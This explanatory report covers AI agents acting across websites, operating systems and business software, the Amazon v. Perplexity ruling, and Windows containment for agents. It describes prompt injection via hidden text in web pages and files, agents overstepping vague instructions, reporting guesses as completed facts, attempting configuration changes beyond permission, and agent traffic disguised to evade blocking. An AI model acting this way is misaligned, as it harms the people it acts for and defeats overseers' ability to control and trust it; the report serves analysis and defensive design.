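# AI agents that act across websites, operating systems and business software: traceability, responsibility and oversight

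## How an AI agent acts on a computer, and what is hard to establish afterwards

An AI agent is software in which a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, an agent can log in and cancel someone's software subscriptions, whereas a chatbot can advise on which ones to cancel. Agents now operate web browsers, desktops, phones and the software companies use for bookkeeping and customer records, often through a person's own accounts and without asking that person about each step. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to establish what the agent did, who is responsible, and whether anyone had a real chance to stop it.

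Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products and used fairly demanding criteria. A system had to work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle new kinds of task. A tool call is one action that the model requests, such as a click, a file read, a database command or a payment.

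Meta had launched Muse, an autonomous personal agent, by early September 2026. OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which Forlini (2026) covered as a direct competitor in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide; they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Work vs Claude* (2026) compares OpenAI's ChatGPT Work with Anthropic's Claude for office work. The index also lists browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and platforms on which companies build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio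 and Salesforce Agentforce.

Use of AI agents is growing fastest in large companies. In a McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% among smaller organisations. These figures are based on respondents' descriptions of their employers and don't measure how many agents are in use or how many actions they take.

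### The loop

A language model produces only text. Some of that text is formatted as a request, such as a request to click a button, and ordinary software executes it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own".

A run begins with a goal in plain language. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, sends the model this goal, a list of available tools and information about the current state, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or rows from a database. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to use one of the tools. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives the model 17 tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, typing and left-clicking. A request to click consists of the tool's name and a pair of pixel coordinates. The harness performs the click and sends back the result, which may be a new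 screenshot or just "OK", and the model replies again. The loop stops when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds.

This loop can run without a person after the first message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user. The model may also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic's guide for developers therefore advises that, if a person is to confirm consequential steps, the check should come before each action rather than each reply, since a single batch can complete a multistep operation. The guide also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without looking at the result. An agent's final message that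 a job is done is therefore weak evidence of completion.

A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, a limit called its context window. Codex resends the whole history of messages, tool calls and results with every request, and when that history passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter version. According to Bolin, part of this version is encrypted data that the user cannot read. The agent continues from the shorter version, so anyone who wants the early steps later needs a copy from somewhere else.

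### Browser, operating system and business software

In a browser, an agent usually works inside a session that a person has already opened. When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a token in the browser and treats every later request that carries the token as coming from that person. An agent in the same browser uses the same token, so it can do anything on the site that the person can. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents ran with more autonomy than chat assistants, and that two of the five in their index gave users no way to step in once a task had begun.

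In the operating system, the agent opens programs, edits files and runs commands with the rights of the user's account, unless the harness confines it. Limits enforced by software outside the agent's control are called containment, and they can cover less than they appear to. Codex's restrictions, for example, cover only the command tool it supplies. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, have to enforce their own restrictions.

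In business software, an agent may send commands through a programming interface instead of using a screen. It often does so under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than an employee. An incoming email or a changed database record can trigger such an agent, and six of the 30 products in the index could then complete the task without human involvement.

An invented example shows how the three places combine. The office manager of a small architecture firm tells an agent to cancel the software subscriptions the firm no longer uses. The agent opens a spreadsheet on the manager's laptop and finds fourteen subscriptions. It uses a service account to check the firm's sign-in system for when anyone last used each one. Three show no activity for 90 days. The manager's browser is still logged in to the three sellers' websites, so the agent goes to each billing page, cancels, and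 reports that it has cancelled three unused subscriptions. One of them was the program the firm's outside bookkeeper uses once a year, in spring, to file the annual accounts.

The manager made one decision, which was to give the instruction. The software settled the rest:

1. It took "no longer uses" to mean no sign-in for 90 days. The manager had named no period.
2. It consulted sign-in dates, and left aside the contract, last year's filing and the bookkeeper.
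3. It went ahead, though it could have listed the three candidates and waited for an answer.
4. On the seller's page it ticked a box accepting that the seller would delete all stored files after 30 days.
5. It judged the job finished and called the subscriptions "unused" in its report, which turned its own inference into a stated fact.

Every choice here was a defensible reading of a short instruction, and no component malfunctioned. Short instructions leave many details open. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a request to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check a calendar and book a table, which sends an agent to many websites the user never named. The study examined eight browser agents and identified 30 vulnerabilities, including cases where an agent entered sensitive personal information into web forms.

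Outsiders can also steer these choices through prompt injection, which is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and web page content as the same kind of input and has no infallible way to tell them apart. For example, a seller could hide a line in its billing page telling agents to cancel a competitor's product as well. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such commands even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains the model to resist them and runs separate classifiers over screenshots and other results, but it still advises developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and warns that logged-in accounts raise the risk. To the company receiving it, an injected cancellation would look just like the mistaken one, with a valid session,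 the right account and a click on the right button.

### Who holds which record

Suppose the bookkeeper discovers the loss in spring and the firm wants to know what happened. Four parties each hold part of the answer. The table covers the case where the agent ran on the manager's laptop. If the product had its own cloud computer, the company that runs the product would hold much of the information in the first row.

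| Holder | What the record typically contains | What it typically omits |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | The instruction, the final message, browser history, changed files, sometimes a list of tool calls | The model's full reasoning; what the seller's systems did after the click |
| Model vendor (the company that hosts the language model) | The text and screenshots sent to the model and the tool calls it returned, for as long as the vendor keeps them | Whether each action took effect; which employee gave the instruction, if the firm shares one account |
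| Website (here, the seller) | The account, the time, the network address, the cancellation request | Whether a person or an agent clicked; the instruction behind the click |
| Employer | Sign-in data, the service account's queries, the invoices that stopped | Which person stood behind the service account; most of what happened on outside websites |

The information available from the first row varies by product. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten gave users a detailed trace of actions along with the model's visible reasoning, and six gave a summary of the reasoning without the tool calls. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. The index relies on public documentation up to the end of 2025, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some may keep better records than the documentation describes.

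Every choice an agent makes passes through the model vendor's servers, but the vendor cannot always supply evidence of it afterwards. Some business customers opt for zero data retention, under which the vendor does not keep their data. Bolin explains that in Codex, the user's side then holds the model's reasoning as encrypted data, with a short readable summary, while OpenAI stores the key but not the data. Reading the full reasoning therefore requires both the customer's data and OpenAI's key. The summary is text the model wrote about its choice, not a recording of how the choice came about.

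Sellers have difficulty recognising a browser agent because it uses a real browser. Six agents in the index presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome traffic from home or local addresses, and only seven published the stable identifiers that would let a site verify them. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise agents by their behaviour, tested seven browsing agents against the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites. Cloudflare detected one, while the study's own method detected all seven, so agents do leave recognisable patterns. Agent attribution, which means linking an agent's click to the account or operator responsible, requires much more than recognising that an agent made it.

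The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants observed that current login and logging practices assume an identifiable human behind each online action, and warned of a growing "traceability crisis". Because of that assumption, the seller's log in the architecture firm example wrongly attributes the cancellation to the manager, who never saw the page. To correct the entry, someone has to match the four records by time and account, usually without a shared reference number for the run, and even the matched records may not be enough for an audit.

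### What happened, who answers for it, and who could have stopped it

Traceability is the ability to follow an action back to the agent, the instruction and the operator behind it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and holds its account, here the architecture firm (EU law calls a professional operator a "deployer"). *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) lists what a trace must establish: which agent acted, on whose behalf, who authorised it, for what exactly, for how long and under what conditions. The firm can probably answer the first three. The case depends on the fourth, because the manager authorised the agent to cancel unused subscriptions, but a logged-in browser session lets it cancel any subscription. This gap between task and access is common when people delegate to agents, that is, give them authority to act within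 stated limits.

Even a perfect trace would not be enough for accountability, which is the ability to establish whether an action broke a rule and who must answer for it. In the cancellation example, the firm chose the agent, the manager wrote a vague instruction, the agent's developer let it cancel without asking, and the model vendor, often a different company, supplied the model that interpreted "unused" as it did. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products in which neither the platform nor the customer can fully see what the other contributed. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that some workshop participants doubted that existing law can handle such cases, since negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The group saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability, which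 requires no proof of fault, so that each company knows which risks it has to price and guard against.

Komaitis and Chowdhury start from a simpler principle: whoever gives an agent its goal, grants it access and puts it to work stays responsible for those decisions. This suggests that the firm is responsible, which may be enough to settle a case about a lost subscription. The principle is less help in dividing the loss between the firm and the agent's maker, who decided when the product asks for confirmation. The bookkeeper has no contract with either the maker or the model vendor, and is an affected party, meaning someone who did not deploy the agent but was affected by its action. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that in long chains of agents and platforms "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice".

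Human oversight means a person's real ability to understand, approve, stop or reverse what an agent does. In a YouGov survey, 56% of Americans said they would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Products often offer less control than that. IT Brief reported on a study of AI browsing tools in which 51% of the 35 tools that documented multistep tasks documented no confirmation before irreversible actions. Browser agents that do ask for confirmation tend to do so only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments, according to Staufer and colleagues. A cancellation is neither a login nor a payment, and because it saves money, a rule triggered by spending would let it through.

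A stop button would hardly have helped the manager either. Twenty of the 30 indexed products document one, but it helps only someone who is watching and knows what to look for, and the manager might well have approved the cancellation if asked. Nobody consulted the bookkeeper, who knew better. The seller could still have restored the account if anyone had noticed the cancellation before the 30 days ran out.

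## Amazon v. Perplexity and who acts when a browser agent shops

A website's log usually attributes an agent's click to the customer whose account the agent used. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, because Comet's built-in agent was shopping inside customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, the customer is likewise the one who enters Amazon's computers, so Amazon's claim against Perplexity would probably fail. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, no federal appeals court had ruled before on how the Act applies to such agents.

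### From the first warnings to the injunction

Part of Amazon's complaint concerned identification. When a browser requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the browser. A site can block a program that sends its own name, but the program can just as easily send another's. In a letter of 31 October 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) accused the company of trying to conceal the agent by "misidentifying Comet as Google Chrome". The motive is Amazon's claim, but Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent is better established. Ropes & Gray, a law firm whose summary follows the court's opinion, reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Comet was not the only agent whose traffic looked like ordinary Chrome traffic.

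Amazon also wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled terms, but had then changed course. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives more of Amazon's account from its complaint. Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that Comet's agent was not permitted in the store, and he replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity was marketing it as such. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it. Amazon then raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September. If this account is accurate, Perplexity must have known that Amazon did not want Comet's agent in the store, which mattered a good deal under earlier case law.

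Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 in the federal district court in San Francisco, under the CFAA and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which a plaintiff must show, among other things, that it will probably win. She called the question close. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers did not change this. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there.

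The ban never took effect. Judge Chesney had delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could turn to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court suspended the ban on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and Comet kept shopping during the appeal.

### The path of a click

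The appeal turned on which computer talks to which. Comet is a program on the user's own machine, and its agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, is an optional feature. When a shopper uses it on Amazon, this happens:

1. The shopper, already logged in to Amazon, asks the Assistant to find a certain water filter there.
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would.
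3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it, with the shopper's instruction, to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back the next step, such as a click on one of the search results.
5. The Assistant performs the click on the shopper's computer, Comet sends the resulting request to Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

The shopper's computer therefore has one connection to Amazon and another to Perplexity, and Perplexity's servers have none to Amazon's. The judges took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, filed jointly with Firefox maker Mozilla and three other groups. Amici curiae, or "friends of the court", advise on a case without being parties to it. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026)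 reports that the judges found the brief's technical account consistent with how both companies described their systems.

So the request that reaches Amazon comes from the shopper's machine, but the choice of what to click comes from Perplexity's. At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that nobody had written the 1986 Act with AI in mind and asked, according to a report carried by Stockopedia, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

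### Why the court named the user

To win a civil claim of this kind under the CFAA, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Judge Milan Smith's opinion of 4 August addressed only the first element, whether Perplexity had accessed a computer.

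The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read that word as meaning a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The software therefore could not be the actor under the Act, but Perplexity still could, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. The judges still had to decide whether the Assistant was the user's tool or Perplexity's.

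The judges did so in two steps, according to WSGR. First, they found that Perplexity did not communicate with Amazon's servers directly, as the technical description showed. Second, they found that it did not use the Assistant to reach them indirectly, because the user entered them with the Assistant's help. They took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision under which accessing a computer means entering the system or a particular part of it. Perplexity received pictures of pages and sent back instructions, and in the judges' view neither amounts to entering.

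The second step is easier to dispute than the first, since two parties can use one tool at once. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers play an active part when they steer the Assistant through password-protected pages. Perplexity replied that the Assistant did everything at the user's direction, so any intent to enter those pages was the user's. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, because the shopper chooses the store and the product, and Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. The judges gave more weight to the shopper's part and did not say how much steering would have changed their minds.

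Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a service that brought a person's social media accounts together, and Facebook users willingly gave it their login details. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have consented, and that continuing after such a letter violates the CFAA. Judge Chesney decided much the same about Comet.

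The appeals judges answered that *Power Ventures* concerned authorisation, and that the court in that case had assumed access without examining it. Power's own systems had also directly caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges compared Comet with *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), where a district court found no access by the maker of a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but Perplexity's servers likewise never contacted Amazon's.

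The judges also read the Act narrowly because the same words define both a crime and a ground for a civil suit. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might have committed a crime by helping. The judges considered that too far from the Act's purpose of punishing hacking.

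California's statute defines access more broadly, including causing input to the logical or memory functions of a computer. The judges nevertheless held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because the California prohibition also applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and they had already identified that person as the user. This reasoning is less convincing than the federal part, because a company whose servers select each click could well be described as causing input to Amazon's computers, even if another machine delivers it.

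The judges also ruled against Amazon on the other conditions for an injunction. Part of Amazon's evidence of harm was the concern that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, which the judges found weak and abstract. Its cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them either. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

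### Amazon's interest in refusing, and the case against using hacking law

Amazon's position is stronger than its evidence of harm so far. A shop that holds people's addresses, payment details and order histories has good reason to want to know when software is operating an account and where it sends the data. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) notes that the transfer of sensitive data to Perplexity's servers was part of the complaint. Agent traffic also affects advertisers. Amazon charges them for showing ads to people and, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, argued that it has to filter out views generated by AI before billing them. Amazon had also explicitly refused permission several times.

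Amazon also has a commercial motive. Its advertising revenue was $68 billion last year, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), and an agent that goes straight to a product leaves fewer chances to influence the shopper's choice. This motive is a reason to be more skeptical of Amazon's account of its customers' interests, though it doesn't refute the privacy argument.

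Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as acting like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide that argument. The shopper comparison seems closer to what the product does, since autofill does not choose what to buy. However, it does not establish who entered Amazon's computers.

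The civil-liberties groups were mainly concerned that a ruling for Amazon would also have covered tools unrelated to shopping. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University joined, dealt with the scrapers and browser extensions that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms. These tools often depend on volunteers who give them access to their own accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute warns that reading the two statutes as Amazon proposed would threaten this work. A platform could then use an anti-hacking law to enforce a ban on a tool that its users had chosen. After the ruling, EFF added that large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate developers of new tools, and that this risk comes up frequently when it advises them.

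These objections concern the use of a criminal hacking statute, and they don't rule out Amazon setting rules for its store by other means. EFF noted that Amazon might have other viable claims. But the worry about research remains if platforms turn to contracts, because a contract can forbid a researcher's extension as easily as a shopping agent.

### Keeping agents out by contract

The judges limited their holding to the meaning of "access" and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Because they assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success, the district court could still reach a different result after hearing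 all the evidence.

On 18 August, Amazon first tried to have the ruling overturned by asking for a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, FindLaw reports. In the petition, Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

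Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. A pop-up told Muse's users that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both moves as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. In the new complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this and the error concerns how those servers communicate, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in doubt.

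A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cite the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. Later that year the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

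Amazon's most direct contract claims, though, are against its own customers, who accepted the Conditions of Use. Amazon could close their accounts or, in principle, sue them, but few shops would want to do that. To use the terms against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them, or find a tort that fits, such as interference with someone else's contract.

Enforcement also requires Amazon to recognise when a visitor is an agent. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, told Bloomberg that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a seller's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps must with restaurants. But a seller can block an agent that identifies itself, so the agent's vendor may lose access that a competitor keeps by disguising its own. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity don't by themselves remove the incentive to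 disguise it.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against users if they are the ones who access its site. *Van Buren* would usually make this difficult. Under that ruling, a person does not exceed authorised access merely by using permitted information for an improper purpose, and a customer with a valid password is allowed into the account. A customer whom Amazon had personally told to stay out would be in a weaker position. Goldman sees a policy problem either way. If contractual bans carry serious consequences, people would have to check that they have permission to visit every site they use. Yet Amazon had stated clearly that it did not want these agents, and he asks why the law should not support that wish. He adds that site owners need the power to refuse access to protect against hostile attacks,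 but will also claim more of it than they should.

The judges also attributed to users steps that they may never have seen. Under the ruling, a shopper who asks for a water filter has "accessed" every page the Assistant opens for that task. The shopper is not necessarily liable for everything that happens on those pages, because the judges decided only who accessed them. But they based the user's role on the initial instruction and did not ask whether the user had watched or approved the individual clicks.

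### The same purchase from a vendor's server

Muse roughly fits a different arrangement, in which the browser runs on the vendor's computer instead of the shopper's. According to TechSpot, Meta said the agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, which keeps users' login details in secure storage. Amazon objects that Muse appears to capture and store credentials, while Meta says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords". Both statements can be true if Meta's systems hold the passwords and the model never receives them.

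The shopper asks for the same water filter, and the agent makes the same clicks. Like the Assistant, it is still a tool. But the vendor's machine now opens the connection to Amazon, so the fact the judges relied on most no longer holds. *Power Ventures* also becomes a much closer match, because users have entrusted their login details to a company, the company's systems enter the platform, and the platform has asked the company to stop. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that such designs carry a greater risk under the CFAA.

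The vendor of a cloud agent might still not be liable. The argument from lenity applies equally, since a shopper who helped a cloud agent get in would be as exposed to liability as one who used Comet. Goldman also cites *Cablevision*, a case about a service that recorded television programmes on the company's equipment at customers' request. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, someone who sends a remote browser to Amazon could be the one accessing it, wherever the browser runs.

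In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), by contrast, Ticketmaster won against the software provider, RMG, on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets and passed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Goldman concludes that courts will have to examine what a provider does to help its users, and that a provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line". He expects inconsistent rulings and expensive defences.

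A second variant shows why the browser's location is an unreliable guide. The browser still runs on the shopper's computer, but the shopper asks only for "a good water filter", and the vendor's servers choose the store, the product and when to buy. The vendor still has no connection to Amazon, but it now decides to go there, a decision the judges in the Comet case credited to the user. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where a company exercises greater control over its agent, even without a direct connection. If courts look to the connection, this vendor is safe and Meta is exposed, whereas if they look to control, the vendor of a cloud agent that does only what its user spells out could avoid liability.

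For now, lawyers can give vendors firm advice only about how their agents connect to websites. WSGR advises vendors to avoid direct links between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. A vendor that follows this advice will keep the browser on the customer's device, and its requests will reach the website from the customer's address and under the customer's login. A cloud browser's requests come from the vendor's systems, so the website has at least a chance of tracing them to the vendor. The ruling thus favors the design that makes an agent harder to tell apart from its user.

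## Agents in the operating system on Windows and on the Doubao phone

A website often cannot tell an agent from its user, and the user's own computer may not be able to either. When someone signs in, Windows creates an access token, a block of data that identifies the account and its rights. Each program that person starts gets a copy, which Windows checks whenever the program tries to open a protected file. If the employer has turned on auditing for that file, Windows also logs the account and the program. An agent normally runs with the token of the user who started it, so the log entry names that user.

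The program name in the log only sometimes helps to distinguish the agent's actions from the manager's. If the agent at the architecture firm opened the list of subscriptions by clicking in Excel, the log would show the manager's account and Excel, just as if the manager had opened the file. The agent may keep its own history, but if it stores that history in the manager's folders, the agent has permission to edit or delete it.

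Sharing an account also gives the agent far more access than most tasks need. An agent that has to read one spreadsheet can open every file the manager can. Microsoft has been working on both problems since October 2025, first with separate accounts for agents and then with containers, which restrict what a program can reach.

### A separate account and desktop

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) presented the first design together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in programs and works on files stored on the PC. The feature is off by default. Once someone turns it on, Windows gives the agent a standard account, which has no administrator rights. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in the ordinary one. The user can watch the agent and take over.

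Programs that the agent starts run under its own account, so Windows can distinguish their actions from the user's. The PC's owner can choose whether to share a folder with the agent, much as they would with a family member or coworker. Windows treats the agent as another user, and Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists a known issue in which shutting down the PC while Copilot was working could trigger the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

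In the first version, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user could withdraw that access only by turning off the whole feature. Later preview builds let the user choose for each agent whether it could always open these folders, had to ask every time, or could never open them. The choice still covered the six folders as a group, so a user who wanted help sorting photographs had to give the agent access to Documents as well.

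Agents could also access any folder open to all accounts on the PC and, by default, any program installed for all users. Only an administrator could turn the feature on, but it was then on for everyone who used the PC.

### Microsoft's principles and its own warnings

Microsoft also set out what a secure agent should look like. The principles that matter most here are:

- **Containment:** agents can come under attack like any other software, so Windows must be able to limit their actions.
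- **Logging:** agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows should be able to verify these with a tamper-evident audit log, meaning a record in which later changes can be detected.
- **Supervision:** users should be able to review the steps of a plan, approve it and monitor how the agent carries it out.
- **Least privilege:** an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and its rights should be "granular, specific and time bound".

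These are requirements for a finished system, and the preview only partly met them. Microsoft said the setting enabled agent accounts, the workspace and access to the six folders. It did not list a tamper-evident log, which would show whether anyone had changed an entry after it was made. The separate account shows only who made the entry. The option to let an agent "always" open six whole folders is also neither granular nor time bound.

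Microsoft's statements on approval don't quite match either. One of its stated goals was that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken, but in describing Copilot Actions it wrote only that the agent "may request" additional approval for sensitive actions or important decisions. The weaker version is more realistic, since few people would use an agent that needed approval for every click, but it leaves the software to determine which actions are sensitive.

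Microsoft warned that models may produce unexpected outputs and that prompt injection could let attackers steal data or install malware. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature* reported that the company advised only people who understand the security implications to turn the feature on. This is sensible advice for a preview, but it would exclude most Windows users.

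A separate account reduces the damage from such an attack but does not prevent it. An agent with access to both the Documents folder and the internet can still follow a hidden instruction in a downloaded file to send out the folder's contents. The log would correctly show that the agent's account sent the files, but the user would still have lost them.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft announced a more precise form of containment, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026 and made it generally available in October. A developer lists the files and network addresses that an agent, or just the code it generates, may use, and Windows enforces the list while the code runs. The announcement of the general release, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), states the principle: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." If the agent controlled the list, it could give itself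 more access when it met an obstacle.

Microsoft's example is a coding agent that has to update a website. It works like this:

1. The developer lets the agent read and change the folder that contains the website's code, and use the tools for building and testing it.
2. The developer also lets the agent read the configuration of the production server, the machine that runs the live site, so that it can see how the site is set up. It may not change that configuration.
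3. While working, the agent concludes that changing the server's configuration would be the fastest way to finish.
4. It attempts the change, and the container blocks it, whatever the model's reasons and whichever tool it used.

The agent in this example has no bad intent, and no attacker has misled it. According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a step that makes sense for the task can still go beyond what the developer meant to allow. The same was true of the cancelled bookkeeping program at the architecture firm. An instruction to leave the configuration alone might have worked here, but the model would have had to interpret and remember it, while the container's rule doesn't depend on the model.

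However, the rule only limits which resources the agent can use, and doesn't prevent it from using them unwisely. Because the agent may change the website's folder, it could also delete half the pages in it. Read access is also risky because server configurations often contain passwords, which an agent could leak if it can also contact outside addresses. The developer therefore has to restrict network access as carefully as file access.

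At the architecture firm, a container could have given the agent read-only access to the subscriptions spreadsheet and limited it to the three sellers' websites. The agent would still have cancelled the wrong subscription, because it needed the billing pages on those sites for the task. To stop it, someone would have had to write a rule about individual subscriptions, which can't be expressed as a list of files and addresses.

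### Process isolation and session isolation

MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in how they affect attribution. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) described two for the first preview. Process isolation puts a boundary around a program within the user's own environment. It is fast and lightweight, which suits coding agents because developers repeatedly test small changes. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works through typed commands, was an early adopter.

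Session isolation runs the agent in a separate Windows session, away from the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. This makes it harder for the agent to imitate the user's windows or type into them, and for data to leak between the sessions. The agent's session has its own account, whose identity is either local to the PC or from Entra, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and sign-ins. Windows attributes everything that happens in the container to that identity.

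| How the agent runs | Whose account Windows records | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | The user's | The user's own rights |
| Process isolation | The user's | A list of permitted files and network addresses |
| Session isolation | The agent's | Access rules for the agent's account, and separation from the user's desktop and clipboard |

Process isolation can therefore contain an agent well and still leave its actions hard to attribute. Suppose the coding agent breaks the website by changing a file it was allowed to change. The container worked as intended, but the change is recorded under the developer's account. The employer can tell from the permissions that the agent could have made the change, but not whether the agent or the developer made it.

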